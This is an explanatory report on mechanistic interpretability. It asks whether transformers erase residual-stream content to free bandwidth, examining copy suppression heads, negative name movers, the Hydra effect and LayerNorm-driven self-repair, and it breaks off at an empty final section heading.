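# Negative heads, copy suppression and self-repair as evidence for erasure in transformers

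## The idea that transformers delete information to free space

A transformer language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It carries a vector, a long list of numbers, through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Some later additions partly or fully cancel earlier ones. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study what trained networks compute internally, have often called this erasure, but the term covers two different explanations. The later component might be correcting the prediction because earlier components promoted some token too strongly, or it might be removing content that is no longer needed so that other layers can use the space.

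In GPT-2 Small, certain attention heads lower the score of the right answer. In many models, later layers partly compensate when a researcher disables an earlier one. Researchers have described both findings as erasure, but other processes can look the same from the outside, so these descriptions don't establish that the models delete information to free space.

### The residual stream and what writes to it

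At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector that stands for the token itself. Each layer then has an attention block and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, and each block reads the stream and adds its output to it. Writing h₀ for the embedding, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, unroll the stream after layer ℓ as

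h_ℓ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + (Attn₂ + MLP₂) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ).

At any depth, the stream is the sum of everything written to it so far. The formula leaves out layer normalization, which rescales the stream each time a component reads it.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the residual stream into a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores become probabilities. Each token has its own unembedding direction, and ignoring the final rescaling, its logit is how far the stream extends along that direction. Adding a vector along the "Mary" direction raises the logit of "Mary", and subtracting it lowers the logit.

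Attention heads move information between positions. A head's QK circuit compares a query, computed from the residual stream at the current position, with keys computed from the current and earlier positions to determine how much attention each position gets. Its OV circuit multiplies the stream at the attended positions by a matrix and adds the result at the current position. An earlier component can influence a later head through Q-composition, in which its output changes the query and therefore which positions the head attends to, or through V-composition, in which its output passes through the OV circuit and changes what the head copies.

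MLP blocks work on one position at a time. In the simplest design, each neuron compares the stream with its input weight vector, then adds its output weight vector to the stream, scaled according to the match.

Because the final stream is a sum, a researcher can measure how much each term contributes to a given logit. A component's direct effect is what its output adds to a token's logit while every later component's output stays fixed. Direct logit attribution measures this as the dot product of the component's output with the token's unembedding direction. Ablation instead replaces the component's output and runs the rest of the network, so later components can react. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) list the usual replacements: a vector of zeros, an average over many prompts, or the component's value on a different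 prompt (resample ablation). They warn that zeros can push the network into states it never normally enters.

A head's direct effect often differs from the effect of ablating it. An early head whose output matters only as input to a later layer may have almost no direct effect, yet ablating it may do great damage. Ablating a head with a large direct effect can also do little damage, a pattern that Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, attribute to later components changing their output.

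### The hypothesis of 2021

Layers in an ordinary transformer can only add to the stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic, concludes that information added to a subspace of the stream (a set of directions in it) stays there unless another layer actively deletes it. The paper therefore treats the stream's dimensions as a kind of memory, or bandwidth, that all layers share. To delete content, some component has to read it and add its negative to the stream.

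*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, a 2026 paper, describes an architecture with a dedicated mechanism for deletion. It has two streams, one of them a scratchpad. Before writing something new, each block can subtract from the scratchpad whatever lies along a learned direction k, in an amount set by a gate. The stated purpose is to remove stale content that later writes would otherwise bury. Standard transformers have no such operation, so if they delete anything, they must have learned to do it with ordinary heads and neurons.

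Transformers might be expected to delete information because the residual stream is crowded. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the dimensions by 25 × 4 = 100 to one, and about as many neurons in the layers above read from the stream. If the stream has 1,000 dimensions, 100,000 neurons write to it in the layers below. Elhage and colleagues concluded that demand for bandwidth should be very high.

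This argument gives a reason why a transformer might delete information, but it doesn't show that one does. According to the same passage, token embeddings and unembeddings mostly occupy a small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves the rest free, and a head, often working with only 64 or 128 dimensions, can easily write where another does not read. Networks also seem able to tolerate some crowding. Under the superposition hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues review, a model represents many more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions and accepting a little interference. Old content may also fade without being removed. Ferrando and colleagues report findings that the length of the residual stream vector grows exponentially from layer to layer in several models. Since each component reads a rescaled stream, an early vector that stays unchanged makes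 up an ever smaller share of what later layers read.

### Two hints in the weights

In a footnote, Elhage and colleagues offered some evidence of deletion, which they called hints. Some MLP neurons have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions. Suppose the input weight is a unit vector w, the output weight is −w, and the residual stream has a component s along w. If the neuron passes s through unchanged, it adds −s·w to the stream, which cancels that component. Real neurons apply a nonlinear function, so the cancellation may be partial or may happen only when s is positive.

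The other hint is that some attention heads attend mainly to the present token and have an OV matrix with large negative eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only multiplies by a number, called the eigenvalue. If a head attends fully to its own position and the residual stream there contains an eigenvector x with eigenvalue −1, the head adds −x, which removes x. An eigenvalue of −0.5 would halve x, and −3 would leave −2x, which reverses x instead of deleting it. Attending to the present token lets the head read the vector it cancels. Negative eigenvalues alone are weak evidence of deletion, since a random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones.

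The footnote ends with the caveat that these mechanisms may delete information only under certain conditions. If a neuron removes a direction in some contexts but not others, the removal looks more like a way to control content than a way to free space.

Later work on the neuron hint has had mixed results. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) reports that in two GPT-2 models and the small model Pythia-160M, almost all of the most frequently active neurons have input and output weights in nearly opposite directions. Most of these neurons are in the first quarter of the network. This fits a general mechanism for clearing space, because a neuron that fires on most tokens is not very selective, and an early neuron leaves many later layers to use the freed space. But the paper lists the pattern among its unexplained observations. It also finds that the cosine between the two weight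 vectors does not fall much below −0.8, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. At −0.8, a unit-length output vector has a component of length 0.6 perpendicular to the direction the neuron reads, so even these neurons write something new while they cancel.

In newer models, such neurons appear in different layers. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared weights in 12 models whose neurons have a second input vector, a gate that controls how strongly they respond. In all 12, neurons that add more of what they detect dominate the early-middle layers. Depletion neurons, the paper's term for those that work against what they detect, appear mostly in the last few layers. Some models also have many conditional depletion neurons in their middle-to-late layers. These work against one direction when a separate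 gate direction is present, which roughly fits the 2021 caveat.

One of Gerstner and Schütze's case studies shows how misleading a neuron's weights alone can be. A depletion neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B reads and writes along the direction for the word "again". It often fires strongly where the true next word is "meanwhile" or "instead", and there it suppresses "again", apparently to keep a similar word from being predicted. But where "again" is a plausible continuation, the gate value can fall slightly below zero, which flips the sign of the neuron's output so that it promotes "again". Gerstner and Schütze left ablation experiments to future work, so their results describe what these neurons are set up to do more than how removing them affects the model.

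### Suppression, deletion and freed bandwidth

Much of the confusion over erasure comes from using the word for claims of different strength. Output suppression means writing against a token's unembedding direction to lower its logit, whatever happens to the rest of an earlier component's output. Deletion means that a component responds to an earlier component's output by removing most of it. The bandwidth-freeing hypothesis is the further claim that components delete used information so that later components can reuse the space.

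The literature does not consistently distinguish output suppression from deleting information. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes a head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the logits of the tokens it attends to, which is output suppression. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) suggests an "erasure/memory-management role" for MLP layers based on their effect on one token's logit. However, a logit reflects only one direction in the residual stream, which has hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

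Measuring deletion takes a quantity that looks at the whole vector. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) proposed one, the projection ratio, in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, a study of a four-layer model called GELU-4L. For a vector b that some component wrote and a vector a, usually the stream at a later point, it is

PR(a, b) = (a·b) / |b|².

It equals 1 when a contains exactly b's worth of content along b, and 0 when it contains none.

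A later head can cancel an earlier head's contribution to a token's logit without reducing the projection ratio to 0. For example, let u be the unembedding direction of some token, with length 1, and let v be a perpendicular direction, also of length 1. An early head writes b = 3u + 4v, so |b|² = 9 + 16 = 25. Ignoring normalization and everything else in the stream, the head contributes 3 to the token's logit. A later head then writes −3u, which leaves 4v and reduces the contribution to 0. The projection ratio is still (4v)·(3u + 4v) / 25 = 16/25 = 0.64. The part along v doesn't affect this token's logit, but any later layer can still read it. The later head would have to write −(3u + 4v) to clear the whole vector.

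| The later head writes | What remains | Contribution to the token's logit | Projection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3u + 4v | 3 | 1 |
| −3u | 4v | 0 | 0.64 |
| −4v | 3u | 3 | 0.36 |
| −(3u + 4v) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −(25/3)u | −(16/3)u + 4v | −5.33 | 0 |

Writing −4v removes most of the vector but leaves the logit at 3, so a study that measures only this logit would miss the removal. The last row shows that a head can also bring the ratio to 0 by writing strongly enough against u alone, which leaves 4v intact. The ratio measures the stream only along b, so a low value is good evidence of deletion only when the later component has written against the whole vector. Other components that write along b also change the ratio.

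The example also shows a weakness of direct logit attribution, which assigns +3 to the early head and −3 to the later head even though together they contribute nothing. Janiak and colleagues point out that the method assumes that whatever a component writes remains until the end.

### Four tests

Elhage and colleagues did not say what evidence would confirm their suggestion. The four tests below are this report's interpretation of what the bandwidth-freeing hypothesis requires.

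1. The removal depends on the earlier output. If a researcher ablates the writer, or blocks the path from it to the later component, the opposing output should shrink or vanish. A component that writes the same vector regardless is not responding to anything.

2. The removal covers most of the vector. The later output should oppose the whole of what the earlier component wrote, and the projection ratio should fall close to 0 as a result. Lowering one token's logit falls short of this, as the example shows.

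3. Some component used the content first. Janiak and colleagues build this step into their own definition of erasure, in which one component writes, others read, and only then does another remove. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) shows how one might check that content is spent. In small models trained to sort, subtracting the first attention layer's output right after the first MLP had read it left the predictions almost unchanged. The MLP's own output was not always so disposable, and in several of the trained models the final readout still needed it. Here the experimenters did the subtracting, so the result shows that information can outlive its use, and leaves open whether a network ever bothers to remove it.

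4. Later components reuse the space. They should write different information into the vacated directions, and they should do worse if the old content stays. The natural experiment is to put the deleted vector back and see whether later layers misread what has since taken its place. Position in the network matters as well: a neuron in the final layer cannot pass, because no later layer is left to use the room. That counts against a space-saving account of final-layer depletion neurons, and of the suppression neurons that *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* finds in large numbers at the very end of GPT-2 and Pythia models. The latter lower the logits of a related group of tokens, such as years, and fire far more often when the next token does belong to the group. The paper's explanation is that they help to calibrate the model's confidence.

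## Negative name mover heads and copy suppression in GPT-2 Small

The best-studied components that counteract the output of earlier ones are two attention heads in GPT-2 Small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Researchers first noticed them while studying a narrow task about names, and later work explained what one of them does on ordinary text.

### Heads that write against the right name

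The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". A model has to prefer the indirect object (Mary), which occurs once, to the subject (John), which occurs twice. This task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated 100,000 such sentences and found that GPT-2 Small preferred the right name in 99.3% of them, by 3.56 logits on average.

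They looked for the heads responsible with a method they called path patching. They ran the model on a normal sentence, then on a version with three unrelated names, where no name is the right answer. For one head at a time, they replaced its output in the first run with its output from the second, but only along the direct path to the logits, and kept all other heads at their original outputs. The MLP layers could still react, so the result only approximates a direct effect. If the lead of "Mary" over "John" shrank, the head had been helping "Mary".

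Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 shrank the lead most. The first number is the layer, counted from 0 to 11, and the second is the head. Wang and colleagues named these the name mover heads, because at the end of the sentence they attend mainly to "Mary" and copy that name into the prediction. Patching 10.7 or 11.10 made the lead larger. These are the negative name mover heads, which also attend to names but make the model less likely to predict them.

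The same reversal appears in the heads' weights. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix, and checked whether that name was among the five tokens with the highest resulting logits. A head's copy score is the percentage of samples where it was. The name movers scored above 95%. With the sign of the OV matrix flipped, the negative name movers scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

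It is odd that two heads lower the logit of an answer that is nearly always right. Wang and colleagues guessed that the heads hedge against mistakes that would greatly increase the loss, which doesn't involve clearing space. The model is trained on cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true next token. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the model gives the likelier one 99% instead of 98%. If that token is right, the loss falls by about 0.01. If the other token is right, its probability has dropped from 2% to 1%, and the loss rises by about 0.69. The extra confidence lowers the average loss only if the likelier token is right more than about 98.5% of the time.

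### Copy suppression, step by step

*Copy Suppression*, by Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and colleagues, explains what head 10.7 does on general text. Their example is the prompt "All's fair in love and", where the next word should be "war".

1. Prior copying. Earlier layers promote "love" as the next word, because it has already appeared in the text.
2. Attention. At the position of "and", the stream now contains a prediction of "love". This shapes the query of 10.7, which matches the key at the earlier "love", so the head attends there.
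3. Suppression. The OV circuit turns what it reads at "love" into a vector that points against the unembedding direction of "love". The logit of "love" falls, and "war" gains probability.

To see how often this happens, McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of predictions in a large body of web text where 10.7 mattered most. That 5% accounted for half of the head's total reduction in loss. In 80% of the sample, one token from the context met three conditions: it was among the ten tokens the stream already predicted most strongly, among the two that 10.7 attended to most, and among the ten whose logits 10.7 lowered most. In one case, the text continued "cocaine and alcohol", and the head suppressed a second "cocaine".

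They then checked the last two steps in the weights. For the OV circuit, they calculated the logits that head 10.7 would add if it attended to only one token. They represented each token by the first MLP layer's output, because GPT-2 Small relies on that more than on the raw embedding. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits the head would lower most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". On real text, when the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases. Often the head suppressed a closely related token even more. After attending to "prisons", for instance, it suppressed "prison" most.

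For the QK circuit, they built a query from each token's unembedding direction, as if the residual stream held only a prediction of that token, and compared it with the keys of all tokens. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the best match was the predicted token. GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a head that attends to earlier copies of the current token might also pass this test. But the matches were much weaker when they built the queries from the tokens' first-MLP outputs instead. The head therefore responds more to the model's prediction than to the current token.

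### How much of the head this explains

A head can pass both tests and still do something else most of the time. To measure how much of 10.7 the mechanism covers, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything else the head does, a procedure they called copy suppression-preserving ablation. A head's output is a sum of vectors, one for each earlier position, weighted by attention. The procedure changes this sum in two ways:

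- For the OV circuit, it projects each vector onto the unembedding direction of the token it came from, and keeps the result only if it lowers that token's logit.
- For the QK circuit, it keeps only the vectors that come from the 5% of context tokens the model is predicting most strongly at that point, and replaces the rest with averages.

They compared the resulting predictions with the normal ones using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If D_CSPA is the average divergence under this procedure, and D_MA is the average when the head's whole direct effect is replaced by its mean, then

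effect explained = 1 − D_CSPA / D_MA.

Applying both the OV and QK restrictions kept 76.9% of the effect. Applying only the OV restriction kept 81.1%, and applying only the QK restriction kept 95.2%. The 2023 preprint and the version published in 2024 give the same figures.

The 76.9% figure depends on the measure. The mechanism explained 82% of the effect when scored by the average change in loss, but only 45% when scored by the size of the change at each token, in either direction. Many other heads in the last three layers also keep more than half their effect under the restrictions, so the score for a head that doesn't copy suppress is well above zero. Head 10.7 still had the highest score.

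The explanation is weakest on the query side. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed head 10.7's attention using only the part of the residual stream along each context token's unembedding direction, they recovered 25% of the effect. Adding the directions of related words, plus a fitted scale and offset for every token, raised this to 61%. On the IOI task, the part of the name movers' output perpendicular to the correct name's direction affected head 10.7's attention slightly more than the part along it. McDougall and colleagues could not say what this perpendicular part represents.

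### Other models

Copy suppression also occurs in models other than GPT-2 Small, but it seems to weaken with scale. McDougall and colleagues ran the QK test on every head of GPT-2 Medium, and the two heads that stood out were among the three most negative on the IOI task. The 2023 preprint of *Copy Suppression* reports weaker cases in the Pythia models. McDougall and colleagues also found heads in Llama-2 7B and 13B that copy suppress on general text, but with much smaller effects. On the IOI task, Llama-2's heads did not divide into positive and negative ones.

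More recent measurements show more clearly that the strongest copy suppression heads have less effect in larger models. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) used the same OV and QK tests to find the two strongest copy suppression heads in each of six Pythia models. On the IOI task, these heads reduced the correct name's lead by about 1.1 logits in the 410-million-parameter model, or 25% of the final lead, but by only 0.2 logits, or 5%, in the 12-billion-parameter model. In GPT-2 XL, the reduction was 0.41 logits, or about 9%. Larger models may spread copy suppression over more heads, in which case counting two per model understates the total effect.

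This trend doesn't fit well with the idea that the heads free up space. By the 2021 argument, crowding grows with depth, so Pythia-12B, with 36 layers, should need more deletion than Pythia-410M, with 24. Yet the larger model has less of this kind of suppression.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that the heads correct an overshoot. They measured the correct name's lead after each layer. In the four smaller models, this lead rose above its final value partway through the layers and then fell back. In the two largest, it peaked at the output, so there was less to correct. They also tracked four of the models during training, and the strength of suppression broadly followed the size of the overshoot. But they did not intervene in training, so they can't show that the overshoot caused the suppression.

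### Why such heads form

McDougall and colleagues discuss three theories, which they call speculative, and none of them involves limited space.

The first is Wang and colleagues' idea that the heads curb overconfidence. Head 10.7 spreads probability across more tokens than any other head in GPT-2 Small, whereas most heads concentrate it on fewer. It also reduces overconfidence the most, which McDougall and colleagues measured by comparing the model's predicted probabilities with how often it was right. (In one sentence of their appendix, they reverse the sign and write that removing the head makes the model underconfident.) They caution that better calibration may be a side effect rather than the reason the head formed.

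The second theory is that negative heads form to suppress naive copying. Most words become more likely to appear again after their first appearance, so early heads may learn to copy them too readily. McDougall and colleagues proposed checking when copying and suppression emerge in training. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) did something close to this in Pythia models of 160 million to 1 billion parameters. Early in training, these models temporarily preferred the repeated, wrong name on the IOI task. At its low point, the 160M model chose the right name only 31.7% of the time.

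At that point a group of heads was already copying the repeated name. The head that later suppressed the name most was almost inactive, with less than 1% of its attention on the name's second mention. A thousand training steps later that share had risen to 85%, and the model was recovering. Dahiya and Blondin transplanted the head's final weights into the early model, which closed 35% of the gap to the fully trained model's performance. At the other two model sizes, the transplant closed 68% and 41% of the gap.

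Copying developed before suppression, as the second theory would predict. The match with GPT-2 Small is loose, though, because these heads suppress the wrong name, which helps with the task, while that model's heads 10.7 and 11.10 suppress the right one. Dahiya and Blondin also leave open why copying develops first, and the order might come from the training data.

The third theory concerns models that use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. In these models, the current word's embedding stays in the residual stream and would raise that word's own logit, so the model would tend to repeat it. Negative heads might cancel this effect, in which case they would at least be removing something left over from the input. But the Pythia models have separate matrices and still show copy suppression, so this can't be the whole explanation. It might help explain why the strongest negative heads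 turned up in GPT-2 models.

### Does copy suppression delete anything?

Copy suppression largely meets the first test for deletion, which is that the opposing output depends on the earlier one. McDougall and colleagues replaced what the negative heads received from the name movers with values from sentences about unrelated names. The heads then attended about equally to the right name and to the first mention of the wrong one, with the gap in attention falling to 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10. The dependence is incomplete because 10.7 cannot respond to name mover 10.0, which runs in parallel in the same layer.

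Other heads may also affect the queries. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which splits weight matrices into smaller, interpretable parts, traces the query of 11.10 largely to head 8.6, which helps reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name. Both results could hold if much of 8.6's influence on 11.10 passes through the name movers.

The second test, that the removal covers most of the earlier vector, is where the deletion reading runs into trouble. The earlier prediction affects where 10.7 attends, which is Q-composition, but what the head writes comes from the earlier token. Let x be the stream at "Mary" when name mover 9.9 reads it, and x′ the stream at the same position one layer later. Ignoring normalization and attention to other positions, the two heads write these vectors at the end of the sentence:

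- 9.9 writes b = a₁W₁x
- 10.7 writes c = a₂W₂x′

Here W₁ and W₂ are the heads' OV matrices, and a₁ and a₂ are the shares of attention they give to "Mary". The vector b is at the final position, not at "Mary", so it can affect c only through a₂. A larger b may increase a₂, up to a maximum of 1, but it cannot change the direction of c. To read b and negate it, 10.7 would have to attend to the final position and pass b through W₂. That would be V-composition, which researchers found in GELU-4L.

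Suppose an MLP layer that had memorized common phrases, rather than a copying head, promoted "love" after "All's fair in love and". The MLP layer's vector could differ from the copying head's in every direction except the one for "love". If the query were the same in both cases, head 10.7 would write the same vector, so it could not completely cancel both of their vectors.

This argument is inconclusive because training could have made W₂ roughly the negative of W₁ for names, in which case c would cancel most of b without reading it. The copy scores show only that the two matrices have opposite effects on a name's own logit. Even for that logit, the cancellation is partial, since "Mary" is still ahead by 3.56 logits.

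Copy suppression also seems to fail the third test, that some component has already used the content. The name movers write a prediction that is used mainly by the unembedding, after the last layer. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 act before then, so they can still change the answer, as a correction should, rather than clearing away content that has already been used.

On the fourth test, little of the network remains after these heads to reuse the space. Head 10.7 is followed by the MLP of layer 10 and the two blocks of layer 11, and 11.10 is followed by a single MLP. McDougall and colleagues measured how much of 10.7's value depends on those later parts. Ablating its direct path to the logits raised the model's loss by 0.0102, while ablating all its indirect paths raised it by 0.0016. About half of the 0.0016 came from the path to 11.10. If 11.10 doesn't receive the output of 10.7, its input still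 contains the prediction at full strength, so it suppresses the prediction again and the two heads together overcorrect.

Wang and colleagues' results show the same interplay. They isolated a circuit of 26 heads that accounts for most of the model's performance on the IOI task and favors the right name by about 3.1 logits. Removing head 11.10 left this lead at 3.13, removing 10.7 raised it to 3.27, and removing both raised it to 4.07, so 11.10 matters much more when 10.7 is missing. In a sense, this meets the fourth test, which requires a later component to do worse if the old content stays. But the later head does worse because it responds to the old prediction itself, not because that prediction obscures something new.

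The best case for deletion starts from these heads' strong dependence on earlier predictions, which also makes them responsible for 39% of the self-repair in one experiment. Some of the indirect effect, about 0.0008 in loss, does not pass through 11.10, and later layers could be benefiting from freed space. A weaker negative head, 8.10, stands out in the calibration results and has three full layers after it. Its direct effect makes the prediction worse at most positions, though it helps on average, so its main role might be to prepare the residual stream for later layers. However, Wang and colleagues found a different role for it on the IOI task, where its output makes the name movers attend less to the repeated name. McDougall and colleagues did not run their ablation on heads before layer 9, so it is unclear how much 8.10 copy suppresses, if at all.

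The 76.9% figure can't rule out deletion either. It measures changes in the model's predictions, so the score would barely change if 10.7 also removed content from directions that hardly affect those predictions. The OV restriction keeps only one direction of each vector the head writes and still preserves 81.1% of the effect. The discarded directions therefore matter little for the output, but deletion to free space would be most likely to happen there. The baseline covers only the direct effect, so it also leaves out any benefit to later layers. Neither Wang and colleagues nor McDougall and colleagues measured the projection ratio for the name movers' output.

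## Self-repair and the MLP layers that push predictions down

Ablating the name movers in GPT-2 Small leaves heads 10.7 and 11.10 with less of a prediction to suppress, so they lower the correct name's logit by less, which offsets part of the drop caused by the ablation. This is one form of self-repair, in which later components make up for some of the direct effect lost when a component is ablated. A later component can also do this by taking over the ablated component's function. That kind of repair is not evidence of erasure, because the later component was never suppressing the missing output.

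### Two explanations for an unchanged output

McGrath and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy model. An input u sets the output x of an early component, so that normally x = u. A later component then adds f(x, u), and the final output is

y = x + f(x, u).

Suppose a researcher sets x to 0 and y does not change. Two different functions would give this result.

| Later component | f in the intact model | y in the intact model | f when x = 0 | y when x = 0 |
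|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure: f = −x | −u | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup: f = 0 if x = u, otherwise f = u | 0 | u | u | u |

In both rows y stays the same and f rises by u, so an experimenter who records only these changes cannot tell an eraser from a backup. They differ in the intact model, where the eraser writes −u and the backup writes nothing. McGrath and colleagues call only the backup self-repair, but later papers use the term for both.

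The bandwidth-freeing hypothesis requires a third component that can read x before f cancels it. The toy model has no such component, so an eraser in it only makes x useless.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. They ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time by replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts, and measured how each ablation changed the direct effects of all later layers on the model's top token.

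For most layers and prompts, ablating a layer did less damage than losing its direct effect alone would have done, even though later layers also lost an input. In one example, DeepMind's researchers ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then raised the token's logit more than it had before. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup behavior came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but DeepMind trained this model without dropout.

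The later layers' response tracked the lost direct effect most closely at layer 23 of 32, where compensation explained 92% of the variance in the changes across prompts. The share of the lost logit that later layers restored was smaller, about 70% at the middle layers, where the effects were strongest.

Some of this compensation came from MLP layers. In the intact model, late MLPs often lower the logit of the top token, and they lower it less after a researcher ablates an attention layer that promotes it. Their share of the compensation grows with depth, and at layer 23 they account for almost all of it. The 92% figure therefore mostly describes layers that lower the logit less, although the Hydra effect is named for layers that take over the ablated layer's role.

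This is why McGrath and colleagues suggest a memory-management role for the MLPs. The MLPs pass the first of the four tests because their opposition weakens without the earlier output, though it doesn't vanish. The study provides no evidence on the second test, whether the removal covers most of the vector, because it measured only the top token's logit.

The study also leaves the third and fourth tests open. When the researchers ablated an attention layer, most later attention layers had nearly the same direct effect as before. This could mean that those layers had not been using its output, or that the layer that compensated for the ablation also supplied the missing features. Layers after many of the MLPs could reuse freed space, but the researchers did not check whether they did. They list as an open question whether the MLPs have a "recalibration" effect across a wider range of tokens.

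Later studies make recalibration more plausible, although they don't examine the same MLPs. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, tested several models on multiple-choice questions and found that later layers adjust confidence after the model's answer is settled. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes final-layer neurons that write mostly into directions the unembedding barely reads. The content they add changes confidence through the final normalization, without changing which token the model predicts, so these neurons can regulate confidence without removing anything from the stream.

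Negative direct effects are also too common to indicate deletion by themselves. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) added up the contributions of individual neurons and attention channels in 18 models. The contributions that pushed the predicted token down typically totaled seven times the net push in its favor. Oskin attributes most of this opposing activity to carrying the stream between layers and keeping it organized so that many things can share it. That is close to memory management, but a sum of contributions to one logit cannot show whether any vector was deleted.

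### Backup heads

The IOI task allows a closer look because researchers know which heads take part. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall and colleagues ablated the three name movers and measured how much each later head contributed to the right name's lead before and after. If those contributions are x_c and y_c for head c, then

share of self-repair = (y_c − x_c) / Σ(y_i − x_i),

where the sum runs over all the later heads. The two negative heads accounted for 39%. Heads whose contributions fell count negatively in the sum, so this is a share of the net repair.

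Backup heads accounted for part of the rest through a different mechanism. They attend to "Mary" less when the name movers promote it. Without the name movers, they attend to it more and raise its logit. In the intact model, backup heads write nothing that cancels the name movers' output, so the second test for deletion has no cancellation to measure.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing the three name movers cut the right name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits on their prompts, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they removed the name movers but held the backup heads at their normal outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57. This was about half the extra contribution from the backup heads, so other components may have compensated in turn.

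The response is specific to what the name movers do. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and change in the output. They ranked all other heads by how much more important each became after the name movers or a matched set was removed. This ranking picked out the backup heads with a score of 0.94 for the name movers and 0.40 for the 16 best-matched sets, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar result in a vision model, where compensation depended on what the missing block had computed rather than on the size of the disturbance.

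Backup heads mostly respond to something other than the predicted name itself. McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the name movers' output along the correct name's unembedding direction from the input to later heads' queries, and most backup heads behaved much as before. These heads must be reading other directions of the name movers' output, which must therefore still be in the stream when they act. This counts against the idea that the model clears the name movers' output once the prediction is in place, although a component after the backup heads could still clear it.

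It is unclear why a model would learn to repair damage that never occurs in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training sometimes breaks components, which would favor networks that can compensate. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that self-repair for name mover 9.9 grew as a model trained further on the IOI task. But self-repair was measured in logits, so it might have grown only because the head became stronger and removing it left more to repair.

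### Repair from normalization alone

Rushing and Nanda moved from narrow tasks to ordinary text, and from whole layers to single heads. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If the direct effect falls by 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

They found self-repair for many later heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models, but it was incomplete. The amount varied widely from token to token, even for the same head, and on some tokens the model did better without the head. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

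Some of the repaired heads were in the last layer of Pythia-1B. In that model the attention and MLP blocks of a layer run in parallel, so no component was left to react. The repair came from the final layer normalization, or LayerNorm, which divides the stream by a factor S proportional to its length. If S′ is the factor after ablation, and direct effects use the original S, then

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE.

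Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, and ablation removes a head with a direct effect of 0.5, so ΔDE = −0.5. Suppose also that the stream becomes slightly shorter, with S/S′ = 1.02. Then

Δlogit = 0.02 × 10 + 1.02 × (−0.5) = 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31.

The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so the self-repair is 0.19. All of it comes from dividing the remaining stream by a smaller number. No later component has changed its output, and nothing was erased in the intact model.

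Rushing and Nanda report that replacing a last-layer head's output with zeros can shorten the stream by around 5%. With this slightly larger change (S/S′ = 1/0.95), the two terms in this example cancel exactly, so the logit doesn't fall.

Ablating a head with a large direct effect tends to shorten the residual stream, because the head's output often points the same way as the rest of the stream. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, S was larger than S′ in about 91% of cases with resample ablation and in every case with zero ablation.

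On such tokens, LayerNorm compensated for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, across many layers and models. This figure is rough, since Rushing and Nanda capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100 to keep a few extreme values from dominating the average. Elsewhere in the paper they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

LayerNorm accounts for only a small part of the backup heads' growth in importance. When Gong and colleagues repeated their ablations with the normalization factors fixed at their original values, about 80% of that growth remained.

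### Neurons that stop opposing

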